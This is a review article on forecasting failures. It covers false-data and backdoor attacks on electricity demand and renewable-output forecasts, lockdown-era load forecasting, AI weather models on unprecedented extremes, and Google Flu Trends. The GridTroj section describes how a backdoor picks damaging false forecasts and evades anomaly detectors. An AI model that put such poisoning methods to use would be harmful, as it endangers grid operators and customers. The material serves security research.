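| 4 | 4 | 2 | 81.0% |

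In the fourth microgrid, forecast errors of nearly the same size had different consequences. In a run with eight altered values, the false forecast was off by 21 kW at the first stage, and the generators made up the difference. At the second stage it was off by 22 kW, and the plan failed because the generators that balance the microgrid could no longer change their output fast enough.

That 22 kW was an error of only 0.8%, since the plan assumed 2,822 kW and actual demand was 2,844 kW. Ordinary forecasts are often less accurate than that. Demand after a blackout is also unusually hard to predict because heating and other equipment switch back on together. In the study's model, household demand after a morning restart begins at more than twice its normal level. Chao and colleagues assumed that the forecast would be accurate without an attack, so their result may be better evidence about restoration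 plans with too little margin than about attackers. Their proposed remedy, keeping more flexible generation in reserve for later stages, would help with both.

They argue that changing a few values is harder to notice than changing many. This is plausible, but they did not run a detector to test it.

### A backdoor designed to raise operating costs

*Mind the Intention* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, June 2026) presents GridTroj, a backdoor designed to disrupt a local grid. It targets forecasts of solar and wind output instead of demand, but the operator faces a similar problem, because overestimating solar output by 50 MW leaves the same shortfall as underestimating demand by 50 MW.

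Earlier backdoors such as BackTime make the model forecast a shape chosen in advance. GridTroj chooses the false forecast by its effect on the operator:

1. It tests which part of the next day is most costly to get wrong.
2. It searches past records for real patterns that would do the most damage if the model forecast them for that period, and adjusts them within physical limits.
3. It selects which of the seven input variables to falsify. Falsifying three did as much damage as four.
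4. It spreads the trigger over several points in the input, often one for each day of past data, because solar and wind forecasts rely on daily patterns.

The researchers tried this on test grids with 13, 33, 69 and 123 buses and on three operating tasks. The table shows the gap between the operator's result and the best possible one, averaged over the four grids. For economic dispatch, the gap is the extra operating cost. For the other two tasks, it also includes penalties, such as those for voltages outside the permitted range.

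| Task | No attack | BackTime | BadTime | GridTroj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage control | 11.0% | 46.2% | 59.9% | 87.3% |
| Economic dispatch | 1.3% | 13.3% | 15.0% | 18.5% |
| Dispatch, voltage and car charging | 3.1% | 17.2% | 19.9% | 27.8% |

GridTroj did 1.3 to 2 times as much damage per unit of forecast error as BackTime. A test that ranks these attacks by forecast error could therefore rank them wrongly.

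In one example on the 33-bus grid, the false forecast overestimated solar power. The operator undercharged the batteries beforehand, then had to buy electricity at peak prices and cut back electric car charging in the evening. When the researchers assumed that the operator could not limit car charging at short notice, their program found no workable way to run the grid.

Two anomaly detectors trained on accurate data did no better than guessing at finding GridTroj's poisoned records (0.504 and 0.505, where guessing scores 0.5). They did better against BackTime, scoring 0.66 and 0.73. A physical check could also expose the older attacks, whose data sometimes showed solar panels producing power at night, but GridTroj's data almost never broke such rules. Chen, Xie and colleagues did not test a training defence such as TimeGuard.

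The published procedure trains the trigger generator and the forecasting model in turn, so the attacker must control the training. Under the stated threat model, the attacker has less access and can see the model's forecasts and the results of the operator's planning program, but doesn't know the model's design or training details. The researchers also allow for an attacker who only supplies poisoned data, but their main results do not separate the two cases. An outside company that provides both the data and the model would be the attacker that best fits the experiment.

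### Demand forecasts during lockdown

The lockdowns caused large forecasting errors without any attacker. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) tested several models on data from spring 2020. The researchers worked for EDF, France's main electricity supplier, which usually forecasts demand with a generalised additive model. This kind of model adds up separate effects, such as the time of year, the temperature and the previous day's demand.

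The usual model's average error rose from 1.39% in the months before lockdown to 4.83% in the first month of lockdown, and its root-mean-square error rose from 1,085 to 2,961 MW. Using the previous day's demand as an input did not solve the problem, because the model had also learned how demand normally changes from one day to the next. For example, it predicted a jump from Sunday to Monday, but under lockdown every day's demand resembled a Saturday's.

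The forecasts were mostly too high, which in the earlier example cost less than forecasting too low. Obst and colleagues say the errors were expensive for producers and grid operators but give no figure. Experts had to correct the model's forecasts during the first few weeks.

The adaptive versions kept the model's effects but changed their weights as new demand data arrived. They used a Kalman filter, which updates its estimates after each forecast error and makes larger updates when the old estimates are more uncertain. In one version, the researchers specified a break at the start of the lockdown, so the filter gave less weight to its earlier estimates.

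| Model | Before lockdown | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual model, fixed | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Kalman filter | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter told of the break | Not applicable | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Weighted combination of models | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The best adaptive forecasts recovered most of their accuracy by the second period. The first days were harder to forecast because there was hardly any lockdown data to learn from. Italy had locked down a week earlier, so the researchers measured how its demand had changed and applied the same adjustment to France. Over the first two days, the typical error was 1,984 MW with this adjustment, against 3,005 MW for the usual model and 2,674 MW for the filter with the break specified. The adjustment later made the forecasts worse, when demand recovered faster in Italy than in France, and the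 average error with it in the second period was 6.09%.

This evidence is retrospective and concerns a real failure, but there are two reasons to expect somewhat worse results in live use. The researchers used measured temperatures instead of forecasts, and they added a model that treated every day as a Saturday after seeing that demand had come to resemble a Saturday's. This model was poor on its own, but including it reduced the combination's first-month error from 3.01% to 2.54%. *Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19* (2021) uses a similar idea, adding weekend data from before the stay-at-home orders to the training records.

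A competition held in early 2021 tested how well forecasting models adapt to live data. Entrants forecast hourly demand 16 to 40 hours ahead for 30 days, in an undisclosed place with average demand of 1,100 MW. De Vilmarest and Goude won with an average error of 10.84 MW, or about 1%. They combined many adaptive models and gave more weight to those that had recently done well. The third-placed entry, described in *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting* (2021), also combined models as results came in.

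In the winners' results, continuing to adapt was much more reliable than adapting once. A linear model fitted on data up to January 2020 had an average error of 22.8 MW in the competition, and a Kalman filter reduced this to 11.2 MW. An additive model that was reset in March 2020 and then treated as stable had an error of 28.4 MW, compared with 22.7 MW without the reset. A similar one-time reset had worked well in France for the first three months. The adjustments learned from the lockdown seem to have become misleading by the following winter.

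Human adjustments did not help the winners. They changed their method during the month, for example by switching for one day to the model that had done best the previous week. Their error would have been slightly lower, at 10.51 MW, if they had kept their original method. This result covers only one month, and it doesn't count against the French experts, who were correcting for an event that their model had no information about.

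### Learning from new data without learning from false data

Like the river agency's weekly refits, fast adaptation lets in false demand records as readily as real changes. A simple updating rule shows how much the speed matters:

new forecast = old forecast + g × (latest reading − old forecast)

The setting g determines how fast the model adapts. Suppose demand has been steady at 1,000 MW and a lockdown cuts it to 900 MW. With g = 0.5, the forecast falls to 950, 925 and 912.5 MW over three days. With g = 0.1, it falls only to 990, 981 and 972.9 MW.

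Now suppose demand stays at 1,000 MW but an attacker makes the readings show 900 MW. Both models produce the same forecasts as before because they receive the same numbers. With the 3% reserve from the earlier example, the fast model causes a shortage after one false reading. The slow model causes one after four, which gives the operator three more days to find the tampering.

An operator could require more evidence before lowering a demand forecast than before raising it, because accepting a false fall in demand can mean cutting off customers, while being slow to accept a real one means paying for plants that aren't needed. With this rule, the operator would commit too many plants throughout the early part of a real lockdown, and an attacker could still waste money by faking a rise in demand.

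Song and Wang's regression shows the opposite danger, that a method can resist unusual data too strongly. With the 200 MW threshold used above, a record that the model mispredicted by 3,000 MW, about the typical French error in the first month of lockdown, would affect the fit only as much as one mispredicted by 0.06 MW. The method would therefore treat lockdown demand as corrupted data at first.

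Combining models can protect a forecast when some of the models fail. In the first week of the competition, a bug replaced two of the winners' models with crude substitutes, and their entry still won. But combining models doesn't protect against false demand records, because all the models learned from the same records. If those are false, the weighting system will give more weight to whichever model follows the false data most closely.

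These studies test poisoning and drift separately. Song and Wang falsified records from years without a sudden change in demand comparable to lockdown, while Obst and colleagues and the competition used accurate records from a period that had one. A combined test could replay the spring lockdown in France twice, once with the real data and once with a false fall in demand inserted a month earlier. It would measure how many days each model took to recover from the real change and how many false readings it took to cause a shortage. *Forecasting time series with constraints* (2025) evaluates forecasts on the competition data and on the later energy crisis, which could serve as two more test periods.

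Better information may help more than a better choice of g. Obst and colleagues knew the date of the lockdown from the news, and an attacker who falsified French meter readings would not have controlled the Italian data. Supply on a grid also has to match demand almost exactly, so an operator can compare demand records with power plant output and cross-border flows. A false fall in demand would show up as a mismatch unless the attacker also altered the output and flow records.

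That comparison would not catch false temperatures, and each extra data source gives an attacker something else to falsify. *Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19* reports that data on people's movements improved lockdown forecasts. An operator could keep such data out of the forecast itself and use it only to confirm that behaviour has changed before letting the model adapt faster. False movement data could then still delay or speed up adaptation.

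## AI weather models tested on extremes they never saw

Like France's electricity models in the first weeks of lockdown, AI weather models can fail when conditions differ from anything in their training data. They learn from about four decades of weather, and the storms and heatwaves governments most need warnings about may be stronger than any in that period. Researchers have tested for this problem by removing strong storms from the training data and by collecting real events more extreme than any in it. Older models did badly in both kinds of test. Newer ones did much better in tests published in October 2026, but they still underestimate winds in tropical cyclones.

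### How a good average hides rare failures

Developers usually rank weather models by root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error, over the whole globe. Tropical cyclones hardly affect this score. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, cite an estimate that they cover about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations. Suppose model A misses the wind speed by 2 m/s everywhere, while model B misses it by 1.9 m/s in ordinary weather and by 8 m/s in cyclones. Model B's score is

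√(0.995 × 1.9² + 0.005 × 8²) = 1.98 m/s.

Model B ranks above model A, even though B's error in cyclones is four times as large. Similarly, *TailWeather* (2026), which presents a dataset of extreme events, reports that models with a low temperature error can still be poor at detecting heatwaves.

### Deleting the strong cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, removed strong cyclones from FourCastNet's training data and then tested the model's forecasts of such storms. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. The researchers measured a storm's strength by its sea-level air pressure, which is lower in stronger storms, and treated 988 hPa as roughly the start of Category 3. They prepared five versions of the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015.

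| Version | What the researchers removed |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| No strong cyclones | Every weather state with pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, 25% of the total |
| Random removal | The same number of states, but none with a strong cyclone |
| No strong Pacific cyclones | States with pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical western Pacific |
| No strong Atlantic cyclones | States with pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic |

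The random version is a control. If it had failed too, the cause could have been the smaller archive instead of the missing storms. The researchers trained each version five times from different random starting values, for a total of 25 models, so that one unusually good or bad training run would not decide the result.

The test used the 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, roughly Category 5 in that dataset. In one of them, Hurricane Lee in 2023, winds increased by 140 km/h in a day. The full and random versions forecast this increase about a day late, and almost all of their 255 forecasts went below 970 hPa. The version without strong cyclones forecast that Lee would weaken at first and kept its pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. An official using that forecast would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm and had no indication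 that the forecast was wrong.

The other storms gave the same result. When forecasts started from a storm already below 988 hPa, the model trained without strong cyclones weakened the storm back towards the range of its training data. A few runs reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable.

Ordinary accuracy checks would have missed all this, because the full, random and no-strong-cyclone versions scored about the same on global weather, tropical weather and Category 1 and 2 storms. They also forecast the paths of the Category 5 storms about equally well, since a cyclone's path depends mostly on the large-scale winds around it, which are not rare.

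The training data still contained plenty of deep low-pressure storms outside the tropics, but these did not help the model, probably because they work differently. Tropical cyclones run on heat released by condensing water vapour, whereas storms at higher latitudes draw on temperature contrasts, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two types of storm.

The two versions with one ocean's strong cyclones removed did much better. They forecast strengthening for every test storm in that ocean, often to well below 970 hPa. In the western Pacific, the model without strong Pacific cyclones matched the full model on 3 of 13 storms. FourCastNet could therefore learn about strong cyclones in one ocean from those in another, though less well than from local ones. A storm with no precedent in one country may still resemble storms elsewhere in a global model's training data.

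Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a physical rule that holds in real cyclones above the lowest layer of air:

g × dZ/dr = V² ÷ r + f × V

V is the wind circling the storm at distance r from its centre, Z is the height of a constant-pressure surface, g is gravity and f reflects the Earth's rotation. Within about 200 km of the centre, the full model's forecasts also broke this rule, but it still predicted strong storms fairly well. Training a model to follow the rule might therefore do little to improve its forecasts of unseen storms.

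The experiment is good evidence that an AI model can fail on extremes while passing ordinary checks. The test is harsh, though, because the model must extrapolate from Category 2 storms to Category 5. The real archive contains Category 5 storms, so a future record-breaking storm would probably exceed earlier ones by a smaller margin. Sun and colleagues expect other AI models to share the weakness because those models learn in a similar way, but they tested only FourCastNet.

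### Rain in Dubai

GraphCast's forecast of Dubai's April 2024 flood at first looked like a counterexample. In ERA5, rainfall averaged over a 100 km square around the city peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours, compared with a previous maximum of 33 mm since 1979. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that GraphCast forecast 55 mm five days ahead and about 41 mm eight days ahead.

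The title's two terms describe ways a model might manage this. It might learn from weaker local storms (extrapolation) or from storms of the same type elsewhere that were at least as strong (translocation), as FourCastNet did across oceans. The researchers favour translocation as the explanation, because the training data contained many similar storms elsewhere between 20° and 50° north with at least as much rain.

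The researchers also traced which inputs affected GraphCast's six-hour rain forecast for Dubai, and found influential inputs from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific. This shows that the model uses distant weather in its forecasts, but it is only indirect evidence that the model learned from distant storms. Retraining GraphCast without those storms would test this directly, but the researchers considered it too expensive.

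Extrapolation seems unlikely, because GraphCast underpredicted even extremes that had precedents. The five heaviest storms of this type from 2020 to 2023 each brought 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 mm, although its training data included a storm with 126 mm.

Blurring is part of the reason. If a model forecasts a band of heavy rain slightly in the wrong place, the squared error penalises it twice, once where the forecast rain didn't fall and once where rain fell that wasn't forecast. Training therefore rewards forecasts of smoother, weaker rain. FuXi, a model from Shanghai, forecast only about 25 mm for Dubai five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead. The storm was equally rare in both cases, so blurring explains the low five-day figure better than rarity does.

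Dubai does not show that AI was better than physics, either. ECMWF found that its physics-based model had also forecast the event fairly accurately.

### Records broken in 2018 and 2020

Because one storm may not be representative, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected a much larger set of unprecedented events. For each land grid cell outside Antarctica and each calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. Anything beyond those limits in 2018 or 2020 counted as a record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. They checked 244,450 grid cells twice a day, so about one check in 1,100 found a heat record.

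The researchers compared GraphCast, FuXi and Huawei's Pangu-Weather with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast. Over all of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi were more accurate than HRES on temperature at most lead times. But HRES was more accurate than all three AI models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. The gap was widest in the first few days of the forecast, and the pattern was the same in 2018.

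The AI models forecast heat records too cool and cold records too warm, and the bias grew almost linearly with the margin by which the record was broken. A model that could never forecast above an old record of 40 °C would miss a 41 °C day by at least 1 °C and a 45 °C day by at least 5 °C. The AI models had no such hard limit, but Zhang and colleagues say they behaved as if they had a soft one. HRES slightly underpredicted heat and wind records, and its error on cold records stayed nearly constant regardless of the margin. The 2021 heatwave in the north-western US and Canada broke local records by up to 5 °C (Tandon, 2026, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*).

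Testing only on record days does not penalise false alarms, a flaw known as the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues therefore also counted false alarms over the whole year, and HRES still had the better balance between false alarms and missed records. They then repeated the test on cases in which both models had *forecast* a record and found a similar result, though with far fewer cases.

The large counts provide less independent evidence than their size suggests, because one heatwave can set records in thousands of neighbouring cells, day after day. The AI models also tended to make errors on the same events, so using two of them to check each other would protect a weather service less than it might expect.

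### The average of what might happen

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison was unfair. Developers trained the three AI models to minimise squared error, so each model's single forecast is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose there is an 80% chance of 35 °C and a 20% chance of 41 °C, and the record is 40 °C. Such a model will forecast 36.2 °C, well below the record, even if it has the chances exactly right. A physics-based run produces one possible outcome, so it will forecast 41 °C in about one such case in five.

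The argument explains why the AI models forecast too few records, but it does not fully explain their larger errors. When 41 °C does occur, a run picked at random from the same possibilities would have given 35 °C four times in five and 41 °C otherwise, for an average of 36.2 °C, the same as the AI model's forecast. HRES did better than a random run should, perhaps partly because of its finer grid. Wessel and colleagues found that HRES was above the average of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in more than 80% of records in 2022. Some of HRES's advantage over the older AI models was therefore probably real.

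Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of GraphCast that its developers had fine-tuned on ECMWF data from 2016 to 2021, a period that includes the test year 2020. HRES beat this version on the 2020 records too, which supports the objection because a lack of precedents can't be the whole explanation.

Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing ensembles with ensembles. They used forecasts for 2022 from the operational version of GenCast, from its successor WeatherNext 2, and from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, both raw and after a standard statistical correction. One of their measures is the Brier score, the average of

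(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability of a record, and o is 1 if the record falls and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the record falls and 0.09 if it doesn't, and lower is better. The table covers heat records on land, with lead times of half a day to five days in the middle columns.

| Ensemble | Records hotter than every member | Typical error on records | Brier score, three days ahead |
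|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based, raw | 39–45% | 2.8–4.1 °C | Baseline |
| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 1.4–2.9 °C | 14% better |
| GenCast | 11–21% | 1.4–2.9 °C | 21% better |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 1.4–2.9 °C | 24% better |

The AI ensembles did best overall, but statistical correction removed most of the physics-based ensemble's misses. Weather services normally correct their forecasts, so comparing the third and fourth rows with the second is fairer than comparing them with the first.

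The result also depends on which data the forecasts are scored against. The table uses ECMWF's operational analyses. In 2022 these contained 795,818 heat records and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. Against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble did better than the two AI models at some lead times. Against readings from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models did better again, with Brier scores 7 to 19% better than the physics-based ensemble's. Still, 50 to 52% of the station records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62 to 63% for the physics-based one. Some of these misses are probably because a grid cell covers a wide area and smooths out local peaks.

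Wessel and colleagues accept that AI models may still have trouble extrapolating. They identified records by comparison with data from 1979 to 2017, but developers commonly fine-tune AI models on later years, so some of the 2022 heat may not have been new to these models.

### 178 cyclones

Chalumeau and colleagues, several of whom work for the insurer AXA, tested three of the newer models on tropical cyclones of at least hurricane strength. They ran GenCast and Nvidia's FourCastNet 3 on 125 storms from 2021 to 2023. For 53 storms from 2025, they used GenCast's operational version and FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2. Each model made an ensemble of about 50 forecasts, starting 12 hours before the first wind report.

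The researchers scored the tracks by turning each ensemble's storm positions into a probability map and looking up the value at the storm's real position. For about 90% of the 41 storms in 2025 with enough usable tracks, FGN gave the real position a higher probability than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did. Based on the difference in average score, FGN's probability was typically about 2.5 times as high. GenCast beat the physics-based ensemble on 78% of those storms and on 68% of the earlier ones. FourCastNet 3 did so on 58%.

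FGN and GenCast forecast peak winds that were too weak in the first days, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of ECMWF's analysis. GenCast had a lower total error around the storm than FourCastNet 3 but underestimated peak wind by more, so a better overall score did not guarantee better wind forecasts.

The weak winds may come more from the training data than from a failure to extrapolate. ERA5 underestimates the strongest cyclone winds, and FGN and GenCast predicted intensities close to ERA5's, even though their developers had fine-tuned both on ECMWF's sharper analyses. The storms looked realistic in other respects. Wind rose as pressure fell, with a rank correlation of −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the analysis.

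Unlike the FourCastNet experiment, this evaluation tested newer models whose training data still included strong cyclones. It covered only storms that formed, so it does not measure how often the models forecast cyclones that never appear.

### Why the studies disagree

Most of the conflicts have an identifiable main cause.

| Apparent conflict | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Physics-based model better on records (Zhang and colleagues), AI better on heat records (Wessel and colleagues) | Newer AI models, and ensembles instead of single forecasts |
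| FourCastNet failed on Category 5 storms, GraphCast succeeded in Dubai | Different events, since only Dubai's storm had equally strong precedents in the training data |
| FGN better than physics on cyclone tracks, worse on peak winds | Different measures |
| AI better on heat records against ECMWF's analyses, not always against ERA5 | Different reference data |

The first row is the most important for public agencies, and Wessel and colleagues provide a fairly direct check on it. They ran the original GenCast, trained only on ERA5, on 2020, one of the years Zhang and colleagues had used. Judged against ERA5, it clearly beat the physics-based ensemble on heat records, so the choice of year doesn't explain the conflict. But the same model came last when judged against ECMWF's analyses, so the choice of reference data can reverse even this result.

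Newer models don't perform best in every comparison. Chalumeau and colleagues mention another benchmark, TCBench, in which an American physics-based ensemble predicted cyclone tracks better than the AI ensembles tested. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) concludes more generally that an AI model has no single level of skill, because its performance depends on the data, task, measure and method of comparison.

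The newer studies leave cold and wind records largely untested. Wessel and colleagues covered only heat, and their result may not carry over to other extremes, given the weak cyclone winds in the 2025 forecasts.

### A blizzard and a heatwave in real forecasts

AI forecasts of the February 2026 blizzard in the north-eastern United States showed the kind of failure one would expect from the older tests. *AI and weather forecasts*, a short radio commentary by Simon (2026), reports that the Global Forecast System, the main American physics-based model, predicted heavy snow several days ahead, while AI models were less certain. The storm left 20 inches (about 50 cm) of snow in New York's Central Park. Simon calls it a gray swan and links it to the cyclone research by Sun and colleagues.

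The link is weak. The storm was the ninth biggest on record in Manhattan, so heavier snow had fallen there before, though some of it may have fallen before 1979, when the AI training data begin. None of the tests covered snow. Simon does not name the AI models or give their forecasts, and being less certain about a storm that may change course is not necessarily an error. The physics-based warning was available, and no reported public decision went wrong because of an AI forecast.

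For London's record heat in July 2022, however, Wessel and colleagues found that every member of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble forecast too low a temperature, both 36 and 12 hours ahead. The AI ensembles, especially GenCast, gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the one that occurred. The comparison is retrospective, because GenCast did not exist in 2022, and the researchers chose the case to illustrate their results.

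Neither case shows that a test flagged a failure before it did harm. However, the older tests identified a risk before most agencies relied on AI models alone. Erich Fischer, a researcher on the records study, told Tandon that the study was a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly. A better check would compare agencies' forecasts for many extremes with earlier test results for the same models.

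### Keeping famous disasters out of the training data

In *Can AI models reliably forecast extreme weather events?* (March 2026), Nath and Palmer called for more rigorous testing before public forecasting agencies widely adopt AI models. Shruti Nath, a physicist at Oxford, later described her group's plan for the tests in *More extreme weather is coming* (2026). Developers would keep an agreed set of "iconic" extreme events from around the world out of their models' training data and use them only for testing. Her examples are the Great Storm of 1987 in southern England and Hurricane Sandy, which struck New York in 2012.

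The main safeguard is the rule for choosing events. An event would qualify if it broke a record or was highly unusual, for example in its rainfall, wind speed or path, regardless of how well anyone had forecast it. This would stop developers from picking storms that suit their models and critics from picking only failures. Nath also wants outside experts to vet the models and training data to be chosen through an open process. Once a model is in use, automatic flags would alert forecasters when the weather differs greatly from the model's training data. Such a flag might have helped with Hurricane Lee, when FourCastNet gave no warning of a problem.

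Nath does not estimate how much computing the plan would take, but the FourCastNet experiment gives a rough idea. Training one version took about seven days on four A100 chips, or 28 chip-days, so the 25 versions took about 700 chip-days. A developer who withheld one set of events and trained the model five times, to allow for chance differences between runs, would need about 140 chip-days for a model like FourCastNet. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather take much more computing to train.

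Withholding extreme events from training also deprives the model of useful data. A weather service would presumably want its working model trained on Hurricane Sandy, so the developer would retrain it with the withheld events included. The test results would still be useful evidence about the training method, but weaker evidence about the retrained model, which was not itself tested.

Withholding one storm may also be too easy a test, because the Dubai and basin results suggest that a model can learn about Sandy from similar storms elsewhere. It is a fair test of how a model handles an event that is new to one region. Testing a model on a worldwide record would require removing every comparable storm from the training data, which in the FourCastNet experiment meant removing a quarter of it. Developers also know how the famous disasters turned out, and could adjust a model until it got them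 right. Adding less famous events, kept secret until the test, would help with this, as would adding ordinary days on which the model might raise a false alarm.

Some tests need less computing because they don't require retraining the model. *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026) offers a free, shared set of high-impact cases for testing physics-based and AI models, though a model may have trained on some of them. Another option is to use years that the models have not seen, but there are few of these. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026), a study of the Indian monsoon, counts 2019 to 2024 as unseen by most models, which gives only six cases of an event that happens once a year. The study adds 14 more cases from 1965 to 1978, which most training data leave out, but forecasts for those years start from poorer data because satellite coverage was lacking.

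### Synthetic storms

Researchers can also manufacture extremes that have never happened. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north to Canada in 2022, and searched for small changes to the weather two days earlier that would send it into the US coast, as Sandy had gone. The search minimises a sum of this form:

(forecast − target)² + penalty for large changes + penalty for noise

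The forecast and target are heights of a pressure surface near where Sandy came ashore. The method closely resembles the attack on GenCast, but Hakim and Agrawal used NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with a learned correction.

In the altered forecast, Fiona turned sharply west and its pressure fell to 919 hPa, compared with 940 hPa for Sandy. On a finer grid, the pressure fell to 929 hPa. None of 1,000 forecasts from random changes of similar size produced a storm close to this one, so it appears very unlikely, but the method does not give its probability. The model's grid was also too coarse to resolve the core of a hurricane. Its unaltered forecast put Fiona's pressure no lower than 976 hPa, when the real storm's was about 930 to 935 hPa.

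A synthetic storm is useful for emergency planning but harder to use as a test of a forecasting model, because there is no real outcome to compare with the forecast. A tester could run the same starting weather through a detailed physics-based model and treat the result as the truth, but if an AI model disagreed, the physics-based model might be the one in error. Synthetic storms might be more useful in training. Both Zhang and colleagues and the FourCastNet researchers suggest adding physically simulated extremes to the training data.

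Flood planners can use synthetic rain more directly, since they want to know what a given storm would do to a river or drain. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026) presents StormGen, a model trained on 268 storms in south-east Texas. StormGen takes the first hours of a real storm and a description of the desired severity, then generates many possible continuations, hour by hour.

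To test the model on unseen extremes, the researchers withheld 96 storm periods with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey in 2017. For a typical withheld storm, about 34% of the generated versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and peak. From one hour of Harvey's rain, the model generated storms lasting 32 to 96 hours, compared with the 71 hours covered by the available record of Harvey.

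This task is easier than the extrapolation at which FourCastNet failed, because the researchers specified that StormGen should produce an extreme storm, whereas a forecasting model has to predict that one is coming. That is no drawback for planning. In two Houston catchments, a catalogue of 12 historical storms covered 60% of a separate set of flood responses, and adding generated storms raised this to 76%. The additions included new combinations of flood size and timing, which matter because timing alone can more than double the peak flow. However, StormGen's storms tend to be somewhat longer and wetter than real ones, and Tsao and colleagues warn planners to treat them as scenarios, not as extra years of records. A planner who used them to estimate how often a flood occurs could overbuild.

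## Google Flu Trends

Unlike most of the weather models in these tests, Google Flu Trends was already in public use when it failed. From 2008 to 2015 it used Google searches to estimate the level of flu in the United States, and eventually in 29 countries. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already measured this through clinics that report the share of visits made for flu-like illness, but its figures came out one to two weeks late, while Google's came out after about a day. Google's estimates described the present, but each was in effect a forecast of an unpublished CDC figure.

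### From searches to doctor visits

The developers, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, let correlation choose the search terms. They counted 50 million common US searches week by week and divided each count by all searches in the same place that week. They then tried each search on its own as a predictor of the CDC figure in nine regions and ranked the results. Adding together the top 45 gave the best fit to weeks held out of the calculation. The total, Q, went into one formula:

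log(I ÷ (1 − I)) = a × log(Q ÷ (1 − Q)) + error

Here, I is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, and a is a number fitted to 128 weeks of data from each region. If a is 1, doubling a small share of flu searches roughly doubles the estimate. Over 42 later weeks, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

Public health officials were among the intended users of Google Flu Trends. *Google Disease Trends* (Copeland, Romano and colleagues, 2013), Google's own account, mentions decisions about stocking vaccine and wording public messages. The head of US flu surveillance at the CDC regularly consulted the estimates alongside official data. The published evaluations measure errors in the estimates but not how much those errors worsened decisions, and they don't identify any decision that went wrong because of an error.

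### Too low in 2009, too high from 2011

A new flu virus, H1N1 or "swine flu", reached the United States in spring 2009, outside the normal season. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) added up the weekly amounts by which flu visits exceeded their usual level. For the first wave, the total was 10.3 percentage points in the CDC's data and 0.3 in Google's estimates. In New York City, flu-like illness reached 14.3% of emergency department visits, while Google's estimate for doctor visits in New York State peaked at 1.4%.

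Google replaced the model that September, and the new one later overestimated flu-like illness instead of underestimating it. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues reported in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013. For the week of 13 January 2013, Google estimated that 10.56% of visits were for flu-like illness, while the CDC's figure was 4.52%.

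Copeland and colleagues say they cared most about the start and peak of the season and less about the number of cases. The model did badly on timing too. By Olson and colleagues' measure, it put the start of the 2012–13 season eight weeks early and its peak three weeks late.

Google had chosen and validated the model using correlation, which could not reveal errors of this kind. If the official figures for three weeks are 2, 4 and 6% and the estimates are 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2%, the correlation is perfect, although the last estimate is only a fifth of the official figure. In 2012–13, Google's estimates were more than twice as high as the CDC's figures but still correlated closely with them (R² = 0.90).

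### Winter terms, news and a changing search engine

The 2009 failure fits the explanation that some search terms tracked winter instead of flu. Of the 55 terms ranked just below the chosen 45, 19 were unrelated to illness, including searches about high school basketball, whose season coincides with flu season. The developers left these out, but nearly half the search volume in the first model still came from searches about flu complications, such as bronchitis and pneumonia, and their symptoms. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) found that during the pandemic, searches for those complications fell below the level implied by official figures, while searches for "symptoms of flu" continued to track the figures.

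*Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (Yang, Santillana and Kou, 2015) describes a later model that took its search terms from Google Correlate, a public tool that found searches matching a given series. The March 2009 list in the paper's *Supporting Information* includes "virginia wrestling" and "aloha ski", but such terms had disappeared from the list by May 2010, after the pandemic. One outbreak outside winter seems to have been enough to remove terms that had matched flu only because both peaked in winter.

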